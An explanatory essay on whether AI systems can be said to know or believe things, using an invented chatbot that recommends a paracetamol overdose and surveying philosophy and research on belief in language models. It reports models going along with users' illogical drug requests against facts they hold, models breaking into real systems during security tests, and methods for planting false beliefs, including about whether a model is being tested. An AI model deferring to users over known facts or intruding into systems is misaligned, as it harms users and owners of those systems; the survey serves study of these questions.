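# Attributing knowledge and belief to AI systems when investigating harmful outputs

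## What does it mean to ask whether an AI system knew something?

When an AI system produces a harmful output, investigators usually ask whether it knew, meaning whether it had the relevant facts, took them to be true, and went ahead anyway. Courts and inquiries have long asked this about people. For a language model (a neural network trained to continue text, which can also hold conversations and operate software), nobody has settled how to answer the question, or even exactly what it means. The answer matters in practice because a system that lacked a fact needs a different repair from one that had the fact and ignored it.

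Suppose a user tells a health chatbot that they take 1 g of paracetamol four times a day for back pain, that it still hurts, and that they want to add something. The chatbot recommends 1 g of acetaminophen four times a day. Acetaminophen is the drug that people outside the United States commonly call paracetamol, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in *Acetaminophen*, so the user would take 8 g a day. The FDA sets the adult maximum at 4 g in 24 hours and warns that too much can cause liver failure and death. Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in *Paracetamol for adults* (2026), also allows no more than four 1 g tablets in 24 hours, so the user had reached the limit before asking. Did the chatbot know that it was recommending an overdose?

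Investigators now face this question. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company wrote that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. It had earlier explained the attacks by what the models believed, but it now considers that claim too strong.

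### The parts of the chatbot

The chatbot is built on a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as running enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. The second, post-training, refines it for use, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Engineers never type in the sentence "paracetamol is acetaminophen". If the model has learned that fact, it is somewhere in the weights, and nobody can simply look it up.

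During an ordinary conversation, the model's weights stay fixed and its context changes. The context is all the text available to the model when it responds. *You don't need long context* (2026) lists what it usually contains: system instructions, the task, the model's earlier outputs, the results of any tools, and the conversation so far. Every model has a maximum context length. If the user had mentioned the paracetamol three weeks ago, and the product had since dropped that message to save room, the model would have no record of it when it recommended a dose.

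Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, gives the model intermediate steps to build on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Presumably both models had been trained on text about coffee beans.

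Tools are other software that the model can use, such as a web search or a drug database, and their results are added to the context. Developers call a model an agent when they set it up to plan and use tools repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. Users interact with an AI system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines as one or more models together with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system. The invented health chatbot might include its operator's written instructions, a memory of past chats, logs, and a filter that blocks dangerous answers. That filter could contain a rule about daily doses that the model never receives, which is one reason to be careful with the phrase "the chatbot knew".

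### Stored information and supplied information

Researchers distinguish between what training has stored in a model's weights and what arrives in the context at the time of use. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) uses the common labels for the two, parametric knowledge and contextual knowledge. The paracetamol case requires both. The model can learn only from the context that the user takes 4 g a day. It has to draw on its weights to know that the two names refer to one drug and that 4 g is the daily maximum, unless the instructions or a search result supply those facts. Recognizing the danger requires combining all three facts.

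This can go wrong even when every piece is available, because supplied text can keep a model from using what it has learned. For example, a model that correctly names the director of *The Dark Knight* may fail to do so when an unrelated passage about medieval poetry precedes the question. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that irrelevant context led six models to disregard the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. Those models are now old and the rate may not apply to newer ones, but the effect is a reason not to assume that a model will use a fact in one setting because it used the fact in another.

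Sometimes what a model learned in training contradicts the text it is given. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that they could push models towards the stored answer or the supplied one by shifting the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, along a single direction. The same direction worked across different kinds of fact and in tasks with retrieved documents. So a model's choice between the two answers seems to depend partly on a general tendency to favour one source, and not only on how firmly it has stored the particular fact.

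### Belief, knowledge and having a fact in view

To believe something is to take it to be true, though it may be false. On most accounts, knowledge is a true belief that the believer does not hold by luck. Accounts differ over what sort of state "taking to be true" is, and over whether a language model can be in it at all. But even with these everyday meanings, saying that a system "knew" something is a stronger claim than saying that it "believed" it.

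Unlike "believed", "knew" implies that the thing known is true. The chatbot may have believed that 8 g a day was safe, but it cannot have known this, because 8 g a day is not safe. An investigator who writes "the chatbot knew that the total was dangerous" is making a claim about medicine as well as about the chatbot, and both must be correct.

The condition about luck matters too. Suppose the chatbot had warned the user against adding acetaminophen, but only because it had confused the drug with a blood thinner. The warning would be correct, and the user would avoid liver damage. Few people would say the chatbot knew the combination was dangerous, yet it would get full marks on a test that scored only its final advice.

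Technical papers use "knowledge" more loosely than ordinary speech does. In a "knowledge conflict", information stored in the model disagrees with information supplied to it. At least one of the two must be wrong, and in the ordinary sense nobody can know something false. A statement that a model "has the knowledge" often means only that the model can produce the right answer under some conditions.

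That ability is a disposition to answer correctly, which is different from having the fact in mind at the time. For example, a pharmacist who would tell anyone who asked that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug might, on a busy afternoon, hand a customer both without noticing. She knew the fact in the sense that she could have stated it, but it didn't occur to her then. A disciplinary panel would treat her very differently from a colleague who noticed and handed both over anyway.

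The same gap appears when an investigator returns to the chatbot the next day and asks whether the two names mean the same thing. If it answers yes, that is evidence of a disposition. But the question makes the connection easier by putting the two names side by side, which the original conversation did not do until the chatbot gave its advice. A chain of thought that read "acetaminophen is paracetamol, so this makes 8 g" before the recommendation would be much better evidence that the model had considered the fact. Whether someone "knew" a thing can also depend on which of its names the report uses.

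### Four explanations of the bad advice

At least four different stories fit the chatbot's answer, and the text of the recommendation would read the same under all of them.

The information may have been absent. That is unlikely for this drug if the model is large and recent, because the equivalence is well known. The FDA's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen* lists paracetamol as another name for the drug and puts the number of medicines containing it at more than 600. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia and concluded that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of them. A fact is more likely to be missing if the model is small or the drug is rare. In that case, developers can train on more data or build a larger model, or an operator can more cheaply connect the chatbot to a drug database so that the fact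 arrives in the context. If the missing item is the user's own dose, because the product lost the message, the product needs fixing and retraining the model would not help.

Alternatively, the model may have stored the fact but failed to use it. Calderon and colleagues found this to be common. The same leading models had stored nearly all of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without a chain of thought or similar reasoning. In one example, a model can complete the statement that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet cannot say which famous band first played there. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. If this was the chatbot's problem, developers could have the model reason first, instruct it to work out active ingredients and daily totals before it names any dose, or train it to make better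 use of what it has stored. Training it on more medical text would probably not help much. The chatbot's task was also harder in one respect than the ones in this experiment, because the models in the experiment were asked about the fact, while the chatbot had to raise the matter of drug names without being asked.

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated wrong answers given by models that lack the correct answer from wrong answers given by models that have it. They found that the second kind is widespread and that telling the two apart helped reduce errors.

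A model with a false belief takes paracetamol and acetaminophen to be two drugs with separate limits, rather than merely lacking the knowledge that they are the same. It would probably maintain this under questioning, allow 4 g of each per day, and reassure a worried user that both amounts were within the limits. Extra reasoning is a poor remedy because careful reasoning from a false premise leads even more readily to the overdose. The fix is to find and correct the error, whether it is in the training data, an outdated document supplied by the operator or the chatbot's instructions, and then to check that the correction holds when users phrase things differently.

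The last possibility, that the model had the correct information and disregarded it, sounds most like guilt. The closest experiment is in *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had shown in earlier work that their five models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. They then sent the models requests that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs, along the lines of "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol" (Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen). GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50 such requests. Llama3-8B went along with 47, and Llama3-70B, the most resistant, refused 21. These are old models, so the figures should not be taken to describe current ones.

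Chen and colleagues read the result as models putting helpfulness ahead of facts that they demonstrably knew, which goes a little further than the evidence. The matching test showed how the models tend to answer in other conversations, but leaves open whether a model registered the equivalence when it complied. The researchers' attempts to fix the problem are more informative. When they told the models that they were allowed to refuse, which adds no information about drugs, GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. For those requests, giving way to the user looks like the better explanation, although permission to refuse may also have prompted the models to check. When the researchers added a cue to recall the facts about the drugs, both models refused 47 of 50 and gave the right reason. The extra refusals seem more likely to come from the models using stored information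 that they had not used before. Llama3-8B, given both hints, mostly refused without giving the right reason, so its refusals are weak evidence that it had recognised the error.

One item in *MedPRESS* (2026), a more recent test of whether medical chatbots yield to pressure from patients, removes some of the doubt by stating the overlap at the start. The user says they want to combine two medicines "even if they overlap on acetaminophen" and then objects, turn after turn, to being warned. A model that gives in may still not know that the combination is dangerous, but it has been told about the overlap.

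If a model has the relevant fact about a drug but disregards it, the repair has to change how the model uses the fact, and adding a drug database won't do that. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests about drugs. It then refused all 100 illogical requests in a new set about cancer drugs, up from 12 before training, and gave the correct reason in 79 cases. However, the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests. An operator who cannot retrain the model can have a separate filter add up the daily dose before any answer reaches the user.

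## Can a language model have beliefs?

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, in people as well as in machines. This matters to an investigator because different accounts of belief call for different evidence. If a belief is a pattern in what a system does, an investigator may be able to establish one from good logs and some further tests. If it is a state inside the system, someone has to examine the system's internals. And if a language model is not the kind of thing that can have beliefs, then "the chatbot believed that 8 g a day was safe" is a figure of speech, and it would be better to describe what the software did.

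### Predicting words and believing things

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) bases a sceptical argument on the fact that a language model predicts the next words of a text. If someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it responds with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the person has really asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the distribution of words in a vast body of human text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The same process completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" and a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire". A reader would see a fact about the world, a line of a rhyme and an event in a novel, but Shanahan argues that the model's basic operation does not distinguish between them.

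Shanahan concludes that predicting the word "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. In his example, a man called Bob gives that answer to his friend Alice. Bob understands that a person has asked him something, means to inform her, and could check his answer by looking at a map or asking someone better informed. A simple question-answering program can do none of this. Shanahan accepts that a model "stores" or "encodes" knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

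Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the whole system that users interact with. He thinks it is a category mistake to attribute beliefs to the bare model. Attributing them to a whole system at least makes sense to him, but he denies that a simple chatbot qualifies, because it has no access to anything outside itself that could show its words to be wrong. He leaves open whether a more elaborate system might qualify. He was writing in 2022, when programs that only answered questions were typical of the technology. An agent that tries a password, receives an error message and changes its plan has some of the contact with the world that he found missing, though a sceptic could reasonably reply that the error message is just more text.

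An investigator who accepts this argument would list the parts of the deployed system and ask which of them could have corrected a false sentence. For the health chatbot, the investigator would check whether it had a drug database, whether it looked up acetaminophen, and whether the result changed its advice.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a related conclusion in 2020. They argued that the meaning of an utterance depends on what the speaker intends to communicate, and that a system trained only on text cannot learn the connection between the two. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. The octopus fails when the other person is attacked by a bear and urgently needs advice, because it has never connected the words to the things they refer to. If the chatbot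 is like the octopus, its recommendation of 1 g of acetaminophen has only the meaning the user reads into it. An investigator would then look for the relevant intentions among the people who built, instructed and sold the product.

One answer, from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen in 2023, is that what a word refers to depends partly on the community that uses it, so a model could refer to acetaminophen by using the word as people do. The argument about meaning also doesn't establish whether a model has beliefs. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl without intending to communicate anything. Lack of communicative intent may therefore be a reason not to treat the chatbot's output as an assertion, while leaving open whether the chatbot took anything to be true.

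### Why the sceptical arguments are not decisive

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that Shanahan infers too quickly how a system works from what it is for. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Similarly, a model trained to predict text might come to distinguish true claims from false ones because this improves its predictions. A model continuing a pharmacology textbook would predict the text better with some record of which drugs are the same. Herrmann and Levinstein think this possibility is worth testing, and accept that models may have no such record.

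*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two broader ways of debunking claims about machine minds. In one, the "robustness strategy", a critic argues that a model which solves one version of a problem but fails a slightly altered version never had the ability to solve it. Similarly, if a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers.

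Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures are evidence, but point out that an ability can be present and fail to show. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than as individual letters. People also have predictable lapses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. The chatbot in the paracetamol case may have had a similar lapse.

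Critics who use the "etiological strategy" explain a model's behaviour by its history. They say that a model writes "I think so" because people often wrote it in the training text, so we needn't suppose that the model thinks anything. Grzankowski and colleagues find this inconclusive too, and argue that both strategies tend to assume what they set out to prove. The history of a behaviour doesn't rule out belief as part of its explanation. For example, if someone learned everything they know about Burundi from books, that history explains what they say about it, but they still have beliefs about Burundi.

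They propose modest inflationism, which accepts ordinary attributions of belief and desire by default unless further evidence overturns them, but is much more careful about consciousness. The default is the weakest part of the proposal, because a system trained on human conversation would sound as if it had beliefs whether or not it did. A more cautious version is still useful to investigators: neither a single failure nor a fluent answer settles whether a model had a belief.

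### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to talk about a system's beliefs without first settling what goes on inside it. He called it the intentional stance: we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and use that to predict what it will do. People do this with chess programs when they say that the computer wants to protect its queen. Shanahan regards such talk as harmless shorthand, like "my phone thinks we're in the car park", as long as everyone remembers that it is shorthand. Dennett gave it more weight. As Grzankowski and colleagues summarise his view, attributing a mental state is justified if it has predictive power.

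An investigator can compare possible attributions of belief by writing down what each one predicts. If the chatbot believed that paracetamol and acetaminophen were different drugs, it should list them on separate lines of a medication chart. If it believed that they were the same drug but gave way to an insistent user, its advice should improve when the user is less insistent. Only further tests of this kind can favour one attribution over the other.

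The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means being disposed to act and react as if it were true. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will say so when asked, take another road, be surprised to see a car crossing it, and infer that the bus will be late. No single response is essential, and a person has the belief if they fit the overall pattern well enough.

Schwitzgebel's account allows for people who fit only part of the pattern. He describes a woman, Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous reactions and judgements of individual people suggest otherwise. He thinks a plain yes or no to "does she believe in equality?" would mislead, and that it is better to describe how she is disposed to speak, judge and react. The same approach suits a model that gives the right drug name in a quiz but overlooks it in a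 consultation. Schwitzgebel's pattern also includes feelings, which nobody knows how to test for in a model, so anyone applying his account to machines has to leave that part open or drop it.

On either view, the investigator needs a wide sample of behaviour. A disposition concerns what a system would do on many occasions, including some that never arose, so a transcript of one occasion is not enough to establish it.

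### Belief as a state inside the model

Other philosophers want to know what produces the behaviour. In 2024, Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein asked whether ChatGPT has a mind. They argued that language models have internal representations, meaning states that carry information about the world, and that the usual sceptical objections fail to show otherwise. They thought beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and judged the evidence that models have these inconclusive.

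Herrmann and Levinstein gave practical reasons for looking inside a model for evidence of belief. Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read and alter every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models offered little behaviour to study because they only produced text. That reason has weakened now that models operate software and break into computers, but researchers still have that access to a model's internals.

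They proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state deserves to be called a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

**Accuracy** means that the state should usually match the facts on subjects where the model ought to be right. If researchers think they have found the model's marker for truth, it should be active for "Paris is the capital of France" but not for "Penguins can fly". Accuracy is required because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well. A state can easily meet this standard by accident. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a published method that scored over 80% on simple statements. When they added sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The method had presumably detected something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

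**Coherence** means that the readings should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is reworded. A model that registers "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also register "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and the denial of either as false. Researchers can check this even when they don't know the answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model should not be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. Coherence alone is also too weak, since readings that track "most Westerners believe this" could pass many of the same tests as readings that track "this is true".

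**Uniformity** means that the same kind of state should mark truth across subjects. A marker that works for the locations of cities but fails for the sizes of numbers would not much help someone investigating a drug error. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the investigator's convenience, because a model could track truth differently for each subject. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from researchers who found that the pattern for truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

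**Use** means that the model must draw on the state when it decides what to write. Suppose researchers ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. They then alter the state that seems to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, pushing it towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the state functioned as a belief. If the advice stays the same, the researchers may have found information that the model contains but did not use.

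Use is the standard that matters most when investigating an incident, because a fact stored in the chatbot may have played no part in its recommendation. It is also the hardest standard to test, because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other things, such as the system's goals. A system trying to help and a system trying to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently.

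In work published in 2025, David Chalmers called for "propositional interpretability", which would explain an AI system in terms of its attitudes to whole propositions. An investigator would want to know whether the chatbot represented that acetaminophen *is* paracetamol, and whether it believed this, doubted it or was only supposing it for the sake of argument. Evidence that the concept of acetaminophen was active in the chatbot would not settle these questions. Chalmers set the goal of a "thought log" that would record a system's relevant beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence over time. Such a log would answer many of investigators' questions, but no incident report can draw on one yet.

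### Planting a false belief and testing how deep it goes

Since nobody can agree in advance on which of a model's states are beliefs, researchers have tried to create some. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and measured how far the model treated them like things that it had learned in ordinary training. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Another was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. At the far end was the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects cuts the pull between them to an eighth. (In fact it falls to a quarter.)

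They compared three methods. The first put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second edited the parts of the network that seemed to hold the relevant association. The third trained the model on about 40,000 ordinary web pages and an equal number of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

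The tests drew on both the behavioural and the internal views of belief. Suppose the planted claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

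Instructions and document training both led the model to use false claims in its work. Under pressure, a model that had only read the claim in its instructions often abandoned it, while a model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Direct editing worked poorly throughout. Document training was least reliable for the absurd claims, which suggests that what a model has learned about basic science is hard to change.

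More thinking did not help much. In a separate experiment, researchers encouraged a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to question its assumptions at length, up to about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model that reasons carefully before acting has found its own false beliefs.

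The internal tests were harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property such as truth from the model's activations. A standard probe classified most of the planted claims as true, even those that the model had only been told in its instructions and would drop when challenged. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between planted falsehoods and real facts, detected most of the planted falsehoods. Among the claims planted by training on documents, it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe detected a planted claim, the model might still have believed it, because planted claims could carry traces of how they were taught. For instance, the researchers noticed that their invented documents used words of surprise more often than normal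 web pages do.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid retraining a model for every new claim. They trained one model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a labelled part of the prompt. They then used that part of the prompt for a claim absent from the training documents. In one test, the claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and the user asked for help with a travel guide to the Canadian capital.

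The "belief rate" is the share of answers that rely on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model was still easier to argue out of a claim than a model trained on documents about that claim alone. A tool that translates activations into words produced few terms such as "false" or "wrong" while the trained model was using a claim, and many more for the original model.

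The score counts a model as not believing a claim if it attributes the claim to a source, but a person who says "according to the packet, the limit is 4 g" may believe the packet completely. In a smaller comparison, the original model followed a supplied claim in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing it in only 8%. Part of the measured increase in "belief" may therefore be a change in how the model talks about its sources. Sutradhar and Roger saw a similar problem when they later rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, since this could teach it to leave the source out without changing what it took to be true.

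They were most cautious about claims about the model's own situation, such as that it was not being tested. For these claims, they reported only whether the model's behaviour changed, because the model might believe such a claim or merely go along with it. An investigator faces the same difficulty when a model's instructions describe a real target as part of an exercise.

### When the belief belongs to a character

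Going along with a claim is similar to playing a role. Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, if a model is asked to speak as Charles Darwin and says that light travels through an invisible ether, the belief belongs to the Darwin character the model is producing. The helpful assistant that answers everyday questions is another character. An investigator would want to know which character the instructions and the conversation had produced, and whether the model would still make the claim when not playing that character.

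Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 15 historical characters (ten real people and five general types). They collected false statements that each character would have accepted, and checked whether taking on the role changed how the model represented those statements. They also had the model assert each statement, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

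Llama 3.3 70B learned to play a character easily, but the change was mostly shallow. After training on 300 questions and answers in character, it identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Training raised the probe reading for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so a model can stay in role without standing by the character's beliefs.

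More intensive training had a larger effect. When the researchers wrote an account of each character's outlook and trained the model to answer and describe itself accordingly, it defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe readings rose by 0.12. They found a larger internal change in a model that was trained on bad medical advice and given no historical character. That training had made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When challenged, it defended false statements 56% of the time, and its probe readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

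These results support a distinction between playing a believer and coming to treat the belief as true, but they don't draw a sharp line between the two. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly track how plausible or familiar a statement sounds, and a statement's probe reading only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. In further support of the distinction, Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on conversations with instructions to pretend a false claim was true did not hold to the claim once those instructions were gone. However, explicit warnings that the training documents were false did little to stop the model from absorbing their claims, except for the most absurd ones.

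The distinction between holding a belief and playing a character who holds it is less reassuring when the model has real tools. A model playing a hacker in a training exercise may send commands to a company's actual server, and the company loses the same data whether the model believed it was in an exercise or was playing someone who believed that. Shanahan and his co-authors noted that a user tricked into sending real money would take little comfort in hearing that the chatbot was only playing a role.

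Tool use also makes it harder to attribute a model's apparent beliefs only to the character it is playing. A model playing Darwin can be wrong about the ether without consequence, but a model playing a hacker will fail unless it correctly identifies the software on the server, reads the replies and adjusts. Its success is evidence that something in the system was tracking the real machine, whatever part the model was playing. That success is much weaker evidence that the model took the machine to belong to a stranger, because the same commands could work equally well on a practice target. An investigator may therefore have good grounds for attributing a belief about the server's software but poor grounds for attributing one about its owner.

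The distinction still helps developers decide how to fix a model. If a false belief comes with a role, changing the instructions may remove it. If training has made the belief part of how the model treats the world, the model will probably carry it into other roles, and the developer will have to retrain the model.

### One model, several verdicts

The accounts lead to different conclusions about one of the models in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems. When the researchers showed it a text that made the same claim and asked what was wrong with the text, the model could identify the law as false. Suppose an engineer had relied on this model to plan a satellite's orbit and lost the satellite. Did the model believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law?

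By Shanahan's argument, the bare model believed neither law. Training had made it likely to continue a physics problem with one formula, but still likely to produce a correction when asked to find mistakes. The engineer's software as a whole might have beliefs if it could compare its predictions with tracking data and revise them.

A follower of Dennett would ask which attribution predicts more. "It believes the inverse cube law" predicts the model's orbit calculation but not its critique, and "it believes the inverse square law" predicts only the critique. If neither predicts well across a broad range of tasks, there may be no further fact about which law the model believed. On Schwitzgebel's account, this is an in-between case, and the investigator should report both dispositions. Grzankowski and colleagues would at least consider that the model had the correct belief and failed to apply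 it, as people do when they answer how many animals Moses took on the Ark despite knowing it was Noah.

On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, the two answers are not enough to decide whether the model believes the law. Researchers would need to find the state that marks the law as true or false, check whether that state stayed the same across the two tasks, and alter it to see whether the orbit calculation changed. They might find that the model marked the law as false throughout and used it anyway. A defender of the role-play view might then suggest that the model was solving problems as a character from a world with different physics, and would want to know whether it still used the law after being told to stop pretending.

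All of them could accept a report that the model used the wrong law in its calculation and could identify the error when asked to look for one. They would disagree about whether to add that the model believed the law, and the engineer's lawyers might disagree even more about whether to add that it knew the law was wrong.

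## When does information stored in a model count as knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about what turns a true belief into knowledge, and each answer gives an investigator something different to test. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five philosophical definitions as conditions that a language model could meet or fail. It counts a model as believing a statement if the model gives that statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. This is a much weaker requirement for belief than Schwitzgebel's, for instance.

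### Five definitions and their tests

Suppose the fact in question is that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug.

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief, but he expects beliefs to fit together. In Fierro and colleagues' version of his view, the chatbot knows that the two names mean one drug only if it accepts this, accepts everything that follows from it, and accepts nothing that contradicts it. It would fail if it agreed that the drugs were the same and then allowed 4 g of each. Every statement has endless consequences, so nobody could pass this test if it were applied strictly, and a tester can check only a sample of the consequences.

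J. L. Austin's definition is more practical. He tied knowledge to the ability to make correct and relevant assertions about a subject. Under this definition, the chatbot has to get only the relevant consequences right, and only with high probability. For example, a model that knows the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also be able to say which league he plays in. For a health chatbot, the relevant consequences are mostly about doses. An investigator could give it lists of medicines and ask for the daily total of each active ingredient.

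Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. Someone who says there are five oranges on the table because she counted them knows it, whereas someone who guessed correctly does not. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model meets the justification condition if it can give a rationale or if researchers can partly explain how it reached its answer. The evidence might be a chain of thought, a citation or a link back to the training text. They leave open which of these is enough, and a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in producing its answer.

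Linda Zagzebski holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from intellectual virtue, roughly a habit of aiming at the truth. In her example, a careful judge convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence, but someone secretly swaps him for the real killer before sentencing. The judge punishes the right man by accident, so he deserves no credit for the result even though he followed a good procedure. Nobody has a full test for whether a model's correct answer is accidental in this way, but researchers can rule out some accidents by removing the part of a question that the answer should depend on. If a chatbot says "4 g" even when the question names no drug, its "4 g" for paracetamol is poor evidence that it knows the dose.

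Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. Fierro and colleagues apply this to models by requiring the fact to be in a "knowledge bank", a store from which someone could extract what the model knows. They knew of no research that had identified such a store in a language model. On the most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs, so a chatbot that called 8 g a day safe would know that it was safe. Williamson would reject that because he holds that only truths can be known.

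Fierro and colleagues also received 105 responses to a survey. Of these, 50.4% came from self-described philosophers, 36.2% from computer scientists, 2.3% from people who were both and 10.5% from people who were neither. The two professions preferred different definitions, which seemed to explain some of their disagreement about when a model can be said to know something. About 38 computer scientists are too few to represent their whole field. Still, an expert witness who says "the model knew" should expect a philosopher and an engineer to interpret this differently, and would do better to say which test the model passed.

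### The case against saying that models know

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that attributing human-like knowledge to a language model is a category mistake. In their view, models meet none of the conditions of justified true belief. Belief, they say, is a mental state that only beings with minds can have. Justification requires reasons, and a chain of thought shows how a model formed an answer without showing that the answer is right. Truth requires a connection to the world, whereas a model's output reflects correlations in text. They propose calling what models produce "knowledgeS", with the S for "simulated".

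Much of this follows from the definitions Krzanowski and Lipińska chose. If only beings with minds can have beliefs, no experiment on a chatbot could be evidence that it has knowledge. They deliberately set aside other theories, and they acknowledge that one of these, reliabilism, could allow for knowledge in animals or machines. Reliabilists count a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a dependable process. They would still have to decide how dependable the process must be, and Krzanowski and Lipińska note that even a 0.5% error rate can do harm when people use a model as an adviser or diagnostician.

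Other philosophers look for a concept that fits models better. L. A. Paul has proposed "model knowledge". Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Native speakers have something like it when they follow grammar rules they could not state. On Davies's account, tacit knowledge of a rule depends on whether the same internal state causes all the responses that the rule would explain. The chatbot tacitly knows that the two drug names refer to the same drug if one state linking them produces its quiz answers, medication charts and dose calculations, but not if it learned a separate phrase for each task. Davies himself denied that neural networks could meet his conditions.

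An investigator can write a useful report without choosing between these views. Krzanowski and Lipińska would object to "the chatbot knew that the drugs were the same", but they could accept that it correctly answered 19 out of 20 questions about the two names.

### Lucky guesses and memorised sentences

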